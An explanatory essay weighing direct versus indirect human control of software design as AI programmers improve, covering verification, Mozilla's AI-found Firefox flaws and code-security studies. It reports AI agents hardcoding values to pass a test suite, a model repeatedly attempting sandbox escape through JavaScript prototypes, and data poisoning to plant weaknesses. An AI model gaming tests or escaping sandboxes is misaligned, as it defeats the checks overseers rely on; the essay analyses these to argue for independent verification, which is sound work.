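# Whether humans should keep direct control of software design when AI can write and verify code

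## What it means to control software design

Software design is the work of deciding what a program must do, how to divide it into parts and how those parts should behave together. For most of the history of computing, people did this work, wrote the code and checked one another's changes for mistakes. AI programmers, meaning AI systems that design, write, test and change software with little or no human help on each step, can now do much of this. Every organisation that makes software therefore has to choose how much control people should keep. People have *direct control* when they write the code or the design themselves, or must approve each change before it takes effect. They have *indirect control* when they set the goals, specifications, limits and release conditions and leave the design and the code to the AI.

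Software engineers disagree about which to prefer. Valentina Servile, who wrote Thoughtworks' *Should we still design code for humans?* (2026), met both camps at a conference in Switzerland in mid-2026. Some engineers there read every line their AI programmers produced. Others cared little what the code looked like and spent their time on the specifications and automatic checks around it.

### From purpose to release

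Suppose a bank wants a program that authorises card payments. A shop sends a request, and the program answers yes or no.

Design starts with a purpose, which here is to let customers spend the money they have without the bank lending by accident. Even at this stage, somebody has to weigh one harm against another, because a stricter program stops more thieves but also embarrasses more honest customers at the till by refusing their payments.

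The specification comes next. It states what the program must do, in ordinary language or in formal logic. An ordinary-language specification might be "Approve a payment if the account holds enough money." A formal version might require the program, given a balance *b* and an amount *a*, to approve the payment exactly when *a* ≤ *b* and, after approving it, to set the balance to *b* − *a*. Writing the rule formally brings up questions that are easy to miss in the English version, such as whether an agreed overdraft counts as money in the account, and what should happen if the connection drops and the shop sends the same request twice.

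The design divides the program into modules, which other parts of the program use through a fixed interface without access to their inner workings. One module might store the balances, another check for fraud and a third exchange data with the shops. The designer decides which modules may change a balance, and whether the program should approve or refuse a payment when the fraud module doesn't respond.

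Then somebody writes the implementation, the code that is meant to meet the specification. Small decisions at this stage can matter a great deal. Suppose the program reads the balance in one step and subtracts the payment in a later one. Two payments of £80 arrive at the same moment for an account that holds £100. Both readings give £100, so the program approves both payments and the customer has overspent by £60. To prevent this, the programmer has to make the reading and the subtraction a single step that nothing can interrupt.

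The program is then checked, and a person or a rule decides when the evidence is good enough to release it. Somebody also has to choose whether to release it to a few customers first or to all of them at once, and who may switch it off.

In practice the stages overlap. Servile argues that people can judge a design properly only by looking at the code, because duplication and tangled dependencies become visible there. It also argues that a specification precise enough to settle everything in advance starts to look like code. If so, a bank that hands over "only the coding" also hands over many decisions about what the program should do.

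### Degrees of control

There are many arrangements between typing every line and stating only a goal. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro published a scale for them, modelled on the levels of driving automation. The programmer Simon Willison summarised it in *The Five Levels* (2026). Despite the name, the scale has six steps, because the count starts at zero. The last column shows how each step applies to the payment program.

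| Level | Shapiro's name | What the person does | In the payment program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the code, with suggested fragments | Accepts a suggested line in the balance check |
| 1 | Coding intern | Delegates unimportant pieces and reviews them fully | Asks for code that formats receipts, then reads it |
| 2 | Junior developer | Works in a pair with the model and reviews every line | Writes the balance check together with the model |
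| 3 | Developer | Reviews code full-time while AI writes most of it | Reads the finished balance check and approves it |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans, as a manager would | Agrees a plan for duplicate requests; agents carry it out |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies specifications to "a black box that turns specs into software" | States the payment rules and the conditions for release |

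People control software design directly at levels 0 to 3. At level 4 a person still approves plans but no longer approves every change, and at level 5 control is wholly indirect. "Dark" refers to robot factories that run with the lights off. A few small teams already work at level 5, including one that Willison visited at the company StrongDM.

An organisation can work at several levels at once. Phoenix, in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, treats the level as a property of the repository that holds a program's code, not of the developer or the model. Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, divides the work more finely, by task, and recommends delegating only as much as one can check easily and reliably. A nightly job that fixes one kind of stylistic fault and proposes one short change can run unattended, but a person should still read the code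 for billing and login systems. By that rule, the bank might leave its receipts at level 5 and keep its balances at level 3.

Most organisations say they are still at the levels where people read the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, sponsored by a seller of AI review tools. In the survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before accepting it. But 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Someone who approves code without following the details formally has direct control, but has less of it in practice.

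### Review, testing and proof

Code review means reading a change to find faults before accepting it. A good reviewer can notice that the code does the wrong thing or will be hard to change later, and reviewing also spreads knowledge of the program through a team. But review cannot establish that no faults remain. Capers Jones, who analysed more than 12,000 software projects, found that formal line-by-line inspections uncovered 60 to 65% of hidden defects and informal ones fewer than half. Reviewers are usually advised to read 200 to 400 lines an hour, so 10,000 lines that an AI programmer writes in an afternoon would take a careful reviewer at least 25 hours.

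A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the result with what the tester expected. With £100 in the account, the program should approve a request for £80, leaving £20, and refuse a request for £120. Tests run the real program on a real machine, and can reveal problems that nobody thought to write about. But they can't establish anything for certain about untested inputs. If the balance and the amount are each 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ combinations, and a computer trying a billion a second would need more than 580 years to test them all. Even then, the tests might miss the fault with the two simultaneous payments, because it depends on timing.

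Tests have another weakness when the same author writes both them and the code. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, points out that tests cannot reveal a wrong assumption they share with the code (a *shared blind spot*). For example, a programmer who never thought of duplicate requests will not test for them either. A program can also pass its tests but do little else correctly. De Moura's example is a C compiler (a translator from the C language into machine instructions) that AI agents built in two weeks. The agents wrote fixed values into the code to satisfy the test suite. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for satisfying a measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

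Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a program meets a formal specification for every input the specification covers. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that a human or a machine writes the proof in a formal language, and a small trusted program, the proof checker, confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, even if it is enormous. De Moura created Lean, a programming language and proof system. He says its checker should be only a few thousand lines long, short enough for people to audit in full. Other programmers have written independent checkers for the same proofs. According to the project's slides, Lean (2026), disagreement between two checkers exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

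A proof cannot establish that the specification was right. The formal rule for the payment program was to approve exactly when *a* ≤ *b*, which does not require the amount to be positive. A request for −£50 satisfies this rule whatever the balance, and the program then sets the balance to *b* − (−50), which adds £50 to the account. The bank loses money even though the proof is valid and the checker accepts it. A proof also does not cover behaviour that the specification leaves out, such as how long the program takes to answer.

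Formal verification has been rare because it took so much work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, a small operating system core whose 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. He expected AI to make the method mainstream. The talk *Provably Safe AI* uses the term "vericoding" for the division of labour that would follow: a person writes the formal specification, an AI programmer supplies both the code and the proof, and a small checker confirms the proof. This is a demanding form of indirect control, in which the person influences the software almost entirely through the specification.

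### What AI programmers can do in late 2026

AI programmers now write and verify software at a scale that few people expected a year or two ago. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the company's new models had helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. The models also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means writing it so that a proof checker can follow each step, and verified software requires the same skill. Ordinary programming has sped up just as much. Jarred Sumner used AI agents to rewrite Bun, a 535,496-line program that runs JavaScript, in Rust in 11 days (Sumner, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026).

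### The case for giving up direct control

The argument for handing over design and code has four premises:

1. Many software flaws come from the limits of human memory, attention and coordination.
2. AI programmers lack those limits, or have them to a lesser degree.
3. AI programmers can verify what they write.
4. Requiring human control puts the limits back.

There is good evidence for the first. Before the move, Bun had bugs in which it used memory after releasing it, released it twice or never released it. Sumner's team ran a memory-error detector over its tests on every change and fed the program random inputs around the clock. Bugs kept appearing because a person had to work out which part of the program would release each piece of memory, and when. One of the team's methods, in Sumner's words, was to "pay really close attention". De Moura cites Heartbleed, a single mistake in a widely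 used encryption library that exposed the private communications of millions of people and went undetected through two years of code review.

The second premise is less certain than the speed of AI programmers suggests. They can read far more code in an hour than any person, but they learned to program from code that people wrote. In Servile's experience, they make more mistakes in a tangled program with inconsistent names, much as people do. That suggests the difference between AI and human programmers is one of degree, and it is changing quickly.

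How far the third premise holds depends on how the code is checked. An AI programmer that writes its own tests can repeat its misunderstandings in them. It can't do this with an independent proof checker, but it can still prove the wrong thing if it also chose the specification.

The fourth premise combines two claims. A person who writes code can introduce faults. A reviewer who can only accept or reject changes doesn't introduce faults that way, but does add delay and may reject a sound design because it is too intricate to follow. The delay is easy to find, since 45% of respondents in the survey Kerner reports named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. It is harder to show that human approval also makes the software worse.

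### Three replies

The accountability reply would hold even if all four premises were true. When the payment program refuses a thousand honest customers, an identifiable person or organisation must explain the failure, repair it and bear its consequences. A machine cannot pay compensation or lose a licence. In practice, people disagree about who is responsible. When respondents to the same survey were asked who answers for code that one AI agent wrote, another reviewed and an automated system accepted, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it. An organisation can accept responsibility for code that none of its staff have read, but anyone making the accountability reply must then show that the organisation could still explain and repair that code.

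The second reply is that people must be able to understand software to change it, fix it and know what they depend on. Osmani uses the term "comprehension debt" for the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it any person understands. He cites Dex Horthy, a software founder who ran a fully automated factory for about four months while nobody looked at the code, and who then needed painstaking manual debugging to find out what had gone wrong. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a similar pattern across companies, in which AI agents sped up the writing of code and the main bottleneck moved to debugging, comprehension and maintenance. A company that sells debugging technology commissioned that survey. Supporters of indirect control can answer that the AI programmer will also fix the software, but this answer holds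 only as long as the AI is able to do so.

The oversight argument is that AI programmers may make mistakes that people would not, or pursue the measure of success at the expense of its purpose, so somebody must be able to notice and correct them. De Moura adds that an attacker who poisons a model's training data could plant subtle weaknesses in every system the model touches, and that ordinary review cannot reliably find them. He proposes a formal specification and a verifier separate from the AI that writes the code, and insists that the verifier be open source and not controlled by any single company. Many organisations do not yet have this separation. In Kerner's report, 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote. Oversight of this kind requires a check that the AI programmer cannot quietly alter, and people with the authority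 and knowledge to act when the check fails, but it does not require a person to read every line.

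## The vulnerabilities AI found in Firefox

In April 2026 Mozilla released version 150 of its Firefox web browser, with fixes for 271 security flaws that an AI model had found. People had written and reviewed the code, some of it decades earlier, and Mozilla employs a team to attack its own browser. The flaws are therefore good evidence on whether human limits leave faults in software. We can't tell from them whether AI programmers would avoid such faults, because the model was reading code that people had written.

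### How the model found them

According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the model was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148.

Mozilla's engineers had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code and point out flaws, but too many of the reports were wrong for the models to be much use. An expert needs far longer to dismiss a plausible false report than a model needs to write one. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement since then to stronger models and a better *harness*, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. Mozilla built the harness on its existing system for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching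 for crashes.

The harness ran many jobs in parallel on temporary virtual machines, each job aimed at one source file. The model was essentially told that this part of the code contained a bug, and to find it and build a test case. It read the file, guessed how the code might fail, wrote a test to provoke the failure and ran it. If the code didn't fail, the model could discard the guess without a person having to review it. Mozilla's engineers then removed duplicates, ranked the remaining reports and wrote the fixes.

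Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. These 180 flaws are dangerous, but most are probably not enough on their own to break into a user's computer. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with few privileges, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Mozilla also rates most flaws by their symptoms, such as a particular kind of memory error, and assumes that somebody could exploit them with enough effort.

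Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month during 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them, and roughly another 37 came from fuzzing and other older techniques. The AI search found the rest, about four in five of the total.

Mozilla published twelve of the reports behind its recent fixes and gave ages for two of the bugs. A 20-year-old bug was in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents. While Firefox was looking something up in a table, a second lookup could start and move the table in memory, and the first lookup then kept using the old address. A 15-year-old bug involved the label on a group of form fields, and triggering it required careful timing across several distant parts of the browser.

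Fuzzing had missed these flaws, though Mozilla had used it for years. One could be triggered by a tiny test page that built a table with more than 65,535 rows and used an unusual setting for the height of a cell. Together these overflowed a 16-bit number, but a random input is unlikely to contain both. Another flaw let an attacker who controlled a website's process choose any image as wallpaper, which the browser's privileged process would then decode. A fuzzer would not flag this behavior. To find the flaw, the model had to infer that the privileged process should not trust images from a website's process.

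### How much human limits explain

The XSLT bug fits the argument about human memory well, because whoever wrote the lookup had to remember that a second lookup might start before the first finished and move the table. The form label bug fits the argument about coordination, because no single part of the code was enough to cause it.

However, Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Such researchers reason through source code much as the model did, but there are few of them and the work is slow. People could understand these flaws, but Firefox lacked enough expert hours to look for them all, and an AI model can do that work at low cost.

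The programming language also matters. At least six of the twelve published reports describe a program using memory after releasing it, or reading past the end of a block of memory. C++, the language of much of Firefox, allows both mistakes, while Rust ordinarily prevents them. Mozilla adopted Rust early but says it can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of C++, and that Rust would remove only certain kinds of flaw. An AI extending the same C++ code would face the same hazards.

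Heartbleed, the flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that de Moura cites, had a similar mixture of causes. OpenSSL let one computer test its connection to another by sending a short message and asking for it back. The message included a figure for its own length, which the code never compared with the real length. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes and receive whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, which might include passwords or private keys. The programmer forgot the comparison, the reviewer didn't notice, and the flaw stayed in released versions from March 2012 to April 2014.

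But the program was written in C, which let it read past the end of the message. A language with automatic bounds checks would have prevented this. OpenSSL was also underfunded. Much of the web relied on it, yet Steve Marquess, who handled the project's finances, wrote in 2014 that it usually received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer.

A more careful programmer, a safer language or a second paid reviewer might each have prevented Heartbleed. An AI could be the more careful programmer, and perhaps the second reviewer. The organization using it would still choose the language, deadline and budget, and could use the AI's speed to release more code instead of checking code more carefully.

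### The flaws AI programmers write

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared code that people and AI models wrote for the same tasks. They collected 787,562 functions (short, named pieces of a program) that people had published in Python, Java and C. They gave the written description of each function to three AI models, which produced their own versions. They then checked the human and AI versions with static analysers, tools that look for suspicious patterns in code without running it.

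In Java, the analysers flagged a possible security weakness in 3.0% of the human functions and in 6.1 to 19.6% of the AI ones, depending on the model. In Python, they flagged 5.6% of the human functions and 5.7 to 8.0% of the AI ones. The overall rates in C were also close, at 8.9% for human functions and 6.7 to 9.4% for AI ones, but the human code had 13,565 high-severity findings, while the models' code had between 5,941 and 11,491. Most of the additional findings in the human code were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory.

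The models' C functions were much shorter than the human ones, probably because they left out error handling and input checks. Shorter code has fewer places for a fault, so the result for C is less favorable to the models than it looks. For example, Qwen, a Chinese model, wrote functions with slightly under half as many lines as the human ones and slightly under half as many high-severity findings.

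These models are also old. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), an earlier version of the study, took its ChatGPT code from GPT-3.5 as it stood in April 2023, and the later version uses the same code for Python and Java. A better guide to current systems is a smaller test that Improta and colleagues ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. They gave it 600 tasks, 200 in each language. Opus's code had about as many ordinary defects as the human code (933 and 947, respectively), but the analysers flagged security weaknesses in 30.2% of Opus's answers and 22.7% of the human ones.

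| Language | Any security finding, human | Any security finding, Opus 4.8 | High severity, human | High severity, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 15.5% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Java | 12.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C | 40.0% | 46.5% | 15.0% | 14.0% |

Only the two Python differences are clearly too large to be due to chance. The extra findings were mostly in certain categories. In Python, the analysers reported 26 possible command injections in Opus's code and 8 in the human code. A command injection lets an attacker enter text that the computer runs as a command. In C, they reported 18 race conditions (timing faults, like the one with the two simultaneous payments) in Opus's code and 9 in the human code.

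The comparison puts Opus at a disadvantage. The researchers chose the tasks because earlier AI models had made similar mistakes on them. Opus had one attempt at each task, wasn't asked to write secure code, and couldn't test its work. A static analyser also reports suspicious patterns, many of which an attacker could never exploit.

Agents working in real projects have done better. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 33,596 pull requests, or proposed changes, from five commercial coding agents and 4,027 from people, made between December 2024 and July 2025. Among the changes that could be scanned for security problems, 2.9% of those by agents and 4.6% of those by people contained a suspicious pattern. People were more likely to leave passwords or keys in the code. Within 90 days, projects reversed 11.5% of the changes they had accepted from people, 6.1% of those from OpenAI's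 Codex and 14.5% of those from an agent called Devin, so the choice of agent mattered more than whether the author was human.

These figures could make the agents look better than they are, since users decided which tasks to give them and may have picked easier ones. The reversal rates also leave out every change that a project never accepted, including almost half of Devin's. Even so, the figures are evidence against any simple claim that AI code is less secure. The kinds of weakness vary less across studies than the rates do. Rabbi and Turzo (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, identified 675 security-related changes among more than 33,000 proposed by AI agents, and injection flaws were again among a small set of recurring weaknesses.

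In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers to build a small website with user accounts. Some used no AI, some used the free version of Google's Gemini and some used the paid version. Their working solutions averaged 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of 5 for security, respectively, but these differences could be due to chance. More experienced programmers wrote safer code. Gemini seemed to help with well-known precautions, since 40% of the solutions written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those written with it. But about 95% of the solutions, both with and without AI, were open to an attack in which another website sends requests in the user's name.

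In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues gave 44 professional developers two security-related tasks each, one to do with GitHub Copilot and one without. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, which is now well out of date. On the harder task, 91% of developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 45% of those without. None of the solutions to either task was fully secure, though most participants believed their code was. The easier task was to connect safely to a server. Every solution omitted the check that the server's security certificate carries the right name, so developers with Copilot neither got the check from it nor added it themselves.

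The studies give no good reason to think that AI programmers avoid security flaws merely because they have more memory and attention than people. Recent models produce about as many ordinary defects as human authors do. The evidence on security is mixed, and the worst results come from older models or untested code.

### Why human and machine errors differ

*Architectures of Error* (Chacón Sartori, 2025) argues that human and AI mistakes can look alike but have different causes. It uses "architecture of error" to mean the mechanisms in a brain or language model that produce its typical failures. People write insecure code because they don't know about a threat, lose concentration, underestimate a risk or put a deadline first. Some do it deliberately. A language model predicts likely code from its training data, so it repeats insecure patterns that are common there and tends to miss attacks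 that the data rarely covers.

The paper compares human and AI programmers on whether their code makes sense as a whole, how secure it is, how much context they can take in, and how consistent and traceable their work is. Both can make similar mistakes with context, but for different reasons. For example, one module of the payment program might count an overdraft as money in the account while another doesn't. A person might cause this by forgetting a decision, or because another team never mentioned it. A model might cause it because the decision was outside the text it was given, or too far into a long text to affect the output. Chacón Sartori recommends documentation for people, careful prompts for models and modular design for both.

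The results above partly fit this account. The models produced more command injections and humans produced more buffer overflows, which suggests that their errors have different sources. Each might therefore catch mistakes when reviewing the other's code that the other tends to miss. The missing certificate check suggests that they also overlook some of the same problems, which is unsurprising because the models learned from human code.

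One objection is that this contrast is too sharp, because people also rely on habit and pattern-matching. Chacón Sartori replies that people have more ways of adapting and correcting themselves, and that a model cannot recognise its own failures unless a human has defined failure. This reply seems weaker after the Firefox work, in which the model tested its own guesses and discarded the wrong ones. People still defined failure, usually as a memory error that another tool could detect, but the model then needed little help to correct itself.

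### Finding flaws and designing without them

Success at finding flaws doesn't guarantee success at designing a program without them. A researcher looking for a flaw needs only one sequence of events that goes wrong, which a crash confirms, while an engineer designing a flawless program has to rule out every such sequence. Testing cannot do that, but formal proof sometimes can.

Even a single model can be better at correcting flaws than at avoiding them. After their experiment, Mousavi and colleagues returned to 38 of the Copilot sessions and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the code allowed outdated encryption. It added the missing certificate check in only 42% of cases, and never mentioned three of the safeguards missing from the harder task. An AI programmer that reviews its own drafts should therefore release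 fewer flaws than the one-attempt studies suggest, but it will still miss some.

The Firefox work also included a success for human design, a single change that blocked a whole family of attacks. In JavaScript, many objects take their default properties from a shared object called a prototype. Outside researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by altering prototypes in the browser's privileged process. Instead of fixing each case separately, Mozilla's engineers froze these prototypes by default, so that nothing could alter them. The logs later showed that the model had tried to escape this way many times and that the frozen prototypes had stopped it. An AI might have thought of the same change, but Mozilla had only asked the model to look for bugs.

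O'Reilly's *The Real Problem with Software Development*, written when Claude 2 was current, argued that building security in from the start almost always gives a simpler program than adding it later. It also argued that people manage the complexity of large programs badly, and that there was no evidence yet that generative AI did better. The Firefox search is strong evidence that AI can now follow the complexity of a large program well enough to find faults, but much weaker evidence that AI can keep such a program simple and secure as it grows.

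Mozilla kept direct control of its code while getting these results. More than 100 people wrote and reviewed the fixes, while others sorted reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. The work took months of long days. Mozilla's experience suggests that an organisation can use AI to find vulnerabilities without letting it change the program unsupervised, although people may then struggle to keep up with what it finds. Mozilla next plans to have the system scan each change as it enters the code, which would help whether a person or an AI wrote the change.

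Mozilla expects to find all the flaws in Firefox eventually, because its modular design lets people reason about whether the code is correct. It also warns that AI programmers could make programs too complicated for people to understand. The difficulty of finding new flaws might then grow as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

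## A proposal to drop program structure made for human readers

Some researchers think AI programmers would do better without the kind of modular structure that Mozilla values in Firefox. Becker and Gottschlich (2017) made a related case in *AI Programmer*, before today's coding agents existed. They argued that programming languages had steadily become easier for people to use, and that this was the wrong goal if machines were to do most of the programming.

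Becker and Gottschlich's system used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It started with random programs, ran them and scored each by how close its output came to a target. The best ones passed on parts of their code, with random changes, to the next generation. This kind of search gets harder as the language gets larger, so they used a language with eight instructions. Eight instructions can form about a billion different ten-instruction sequences, while 100 can form a hundred billion billion. The language had no types, which stop a program from, say, adding a customer's name to a balance. They thought types guard against human mistakes but do little for a machine.

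Dropping structure meant for human readers made sense for a random search. But current AI programmers learned from human code, so its familiar names and patterns help them. Strict languages such as Rust also help them avoid memory errors.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, extend the argument from languages to the structure of whole programs. They mainly criticize *information hiding*, the principle that each module should keep its design decisions private. They argue that modules and information hiding exist mainly to suit human working memory, and that AI programmers write worse code when they have to follow these conventions. If they are right, keeping code readable for people lowers its quality, so direct control has a drawback beyond the delay of human review.

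### How programs came to have modules

Wang and colleagues begin their history with the psychologist George Miller, who concluded in 1956 that people can hold seven items in mind at once, plus or minus two. Later estimates are closer to four. Even a modest program has thousands of parts that can affect one another. At a NATO conference in 1968, computer scientists spoke of a "software crisis" because large programs had become hard to manage. That same year, Edsger Dijkstra argued against GOTO, an instruction that jumps to any other place in a program, because these jumps make it hard to follow the order in which instructions run.

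David Parnas introduced information hiding in 1972. In the payment program, for example, other modules may call the balance module to subtract £80, but their code doesn't depend on whether that module stores balances in pounds or pence.

In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, Frederick Brooks divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. *Essential difficulties* come from the problem itself, and *accidental difficulties* come from the tools and methods used to solve it. For example, a bank's software must handle two shops charging the same account at the same moment, whatever language it is written in, so that difficulty is essential. Having to release memory by hand is an accidental difficulty, and a better language can remove it.

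Wang and colleagues accept this distinction but argue that modules also hide essential difficulty from programmers who couldn't otherwise cope with it. They see later inventions the same way, including microservices, which split a large program into small services that run separately. They think a language model doesn't need this protection because it can take in millions of tokens (words or fragments of words) at once.

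Brooks's distinction between essential and accidental difficulties also counts against the proposal, because removing modules doesn't remove the essential ones. An AI that can see the whole payment program still has to handle two payments arriving at the same time, and without modules it must also rule out interference from every part of the code that can access a balance.

### The harm that boundaries might do

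Wang and colleagues' main argument concerns memory. A language model can work with a lot of text during a session, but forgets it afterwards unless something outside the model keeps a record. Human teams remember why a strange workaround exists or which module they must not touch. Wang and colleagues think boundaries between modules work for people because people have this background knowledge. An AI agent doesn't, so it has to guess when an interface hides something it needs.

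They illustrate this with a system that manages perishable food. One module has each item's expiry date but doesn't expose it through its interface. An agent that needs to pass the date on hides it in the last decimals of the item's weight, so that 1.25 kg becomes 1.250001719842 kg. Months later, another agent rounds the weight because the extra digits look unnecessary. This erases the date, and the system sells fresh stock at a 99% discount.

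In another example, one part of a program sends decimal numbers to a part designed for whole numbers. An agent adds a rounding step to make the program run. A later agent doesn't know why the step is there, mistakes it for an essential requirement and builds something more complicated around it. Wang and colleagues call the accumulated result "AI-software technical debt".

Both stories are invented, and both problems have ordinary remedies. The food module's interface is bad because it hides the expiry date, which other modules need. Adding the date would fix this and leave everything else hidden. The rounding step needs an explanatory comment and a test that fails if somebody removes the step too early. The worry behind the stories is still reasonable, because an agent that starts each session with no memory of the last one depends on whatever was written down.

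### Three replacements for modules

Wang and colleagues propose Invisible Software Engineering, which would make the whole program visible to the AI and guide its work with signals attached to the code. They take the idea from ants, which coordinate by leaving chemical trails for one another. The approach has three mechanisms.

The first is a memory that fades. When an agent adds a workaround, the system gives it a weight *M*₀, and after a time Δ*t* the weight is

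*M*ₜ = *M*₀e^(−λΔ*t*)

where λ sets the speed of decay. If λ is 0.1 a day, the weight halves about every seven days, and after 30 days it is down to 5% of its starting value. A weight near zero is the signal for the next agent to delete the workaround. The decay should start only when the original trouble stops, because λ depends on how erratic the program's data are.

But some problems recur after long gaps. For example, the payment program might need a workaround for the one night a year when the clocks go back. An hour of payments then carries the same times as the hour before, and the program might mistake legitimate payments for duplicates. The data look normal for the rest of the year, so the workaround's weight falls to almost nothing, and an agent may delete it months before the bank needs it again. A smaller λ would protect it, but would also protect obsolete workarounds. To keep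 half the weight after a year, λ would have to be about 0.0019 a day, and an obsolete workaround's weight would then take more than four years to fall to 5%. A test that simulates the clock change would be more reliable, because its value doesn't depend on how recently the problem occurred.

The second mechanism steers agents away from risky places. Each module receives a volatility score,

*V* = α*D* + βω

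where *D* is the number of other parts of the program that depend on the module, ω is how often it changes, and α and β are weights. Suppose that 40 modules depend on the balance module, which changes twice a month, while three depend on the receipts module, which changes ten times a month. If α and β are both 1, the scores are 42 and 13, so an agent should prefer to make its change in the receipts module. If β is 5, the scores are 50 and 53, and the preference reverses. Wang and colleagues suggest no values for the weights.

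The score also measures the risk of changing a module but not the need to change it. Fixing the fault with two simultaneous payments, for example, requires changing the balance module. An agent trying to avoid that module might instead add a short delay to the modules that deal with shops, which would make the fault rarer without removing it. A volatility score would also have counted against Mozilla's decision to freeze JavaScript prototypes, because a great deal of code depends on them.

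The third mechanism is meant to keep incompatible pieces of code apart. A list of numbers, called a vector, represents the purpose of each piece, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar their purposes are. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The penalty for combining two pieces is

*R* = max(0, τ − cos)

where τ is a threshold. If τ is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4. If the cosine is 0.8, there is no penalty. Wang and colleagues imagine an agent trying to add a slow logging routine to a fast physics simulation, and the penalty pushes it elsewhere.

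However, two pieces of code with similar purposes can still be unsafe together. In the payment program, two functions that both subtract money from an account have nearly the same purpose, so their penalty is zero, yet together they can overdraw the account. The code that records every change for the bank's auditors has quite a different purpose from the code that changes the balance, so the pair might receive a penalty even though the bank needs them together.

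It is also unclear how the penalty would reach the AI. Wang and colleagues describe it as a spike in loss that steers the model before it writes the code. Loss is a number that training reduces by adjusting the model, and a trained model doesn't normally calculate it while writing. Another program would have to compare the proposed code with the existing code and return the result, much as a test does now.

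Wang and colleagues have not tested any of this. They offer what they call an imagined example, a system that observes the atmosphere over the Beibu Gulf for 100 years. The first author has helped design a real system of this kind since 2023, but the events are fictional. When some sensors develop a fault, an agent avoids the central module and adds a correction of 1.25 degrees near the sensors. Engineers repair the sensors three months later, after which the weight of the correction fades and another agent deletes it. The penalty then keeps a logging routine out of a simulation. Each mechanism succeeds because the events suit it, since the fault really is at the edge of the system and never returns.

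Parts of the proposal could be useful without the rest. An agent would probably benefit from knowing how many modules depend on the one it is about to change, or why an earlier agent added a workaround. Neither requires a program without modules, and the volatility score needs modules because it counts what depends on each one.

### Reasons for modules that don't depend on memory

Parnas wanted programs to be easier to understand, as Wang and colleagues point out, but he also wanted separate groups to be able to work with little communication. He wanted it to be possible to change one module drastically without changing the others, too. *Assessing Problem Decomposition in CS1 for the GenAI Era* (2025) summarises his rule as hiding decisions that are difficult or likely to change. It adds that the rule can also be seen as a way to relieve working memory.

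Suppose the bank decides to store balances in pence instead of pounds. If only the balance module depends on how balances are stored, only that module has to change. If 40 modules read the stored number directly, all 40 have to change at once, and any that an agent overlooks will treat 8,000 pence as £8,000. Perfect memory would make all 40 easier to find, but a person or an agent would still have to change and test each one.

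Modules also make proofs shorter. If only the balance module can alter a balance, a proof that no balance falls below zero needs to cover only that module, and it remains valid when an agent rewrites the receipt code. If any code can alter a balance, the proof has to cover the whole program and be rechecked after every change. Other boundaries, such as Firefox's sandbox, exist for security, regardless of how much a programmer can remember.

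Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of this, saying that modules control dependencies, allow verification, let parts of a program be developed separately and help establish accountability. But they regard human memory as the fundamental reason for having modules, and their three mechanisms replace only some of the other benefits.

Daniel Jackson, who teaches software design at MIT, draws nearly the opposite conclusion about what AI needs. On his website Essence of Software, he argued in 2025 that language models do badly in large programs because the programs aren't modular enough. The models make changes in arbitrary places and break things that used to work. Giving them access to more of the program makes it harder to keep changes local, and it costs more because they have more to read. If the modules were truly independent, a model could write each one while seeing only that module, without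 changing the properties of the others.

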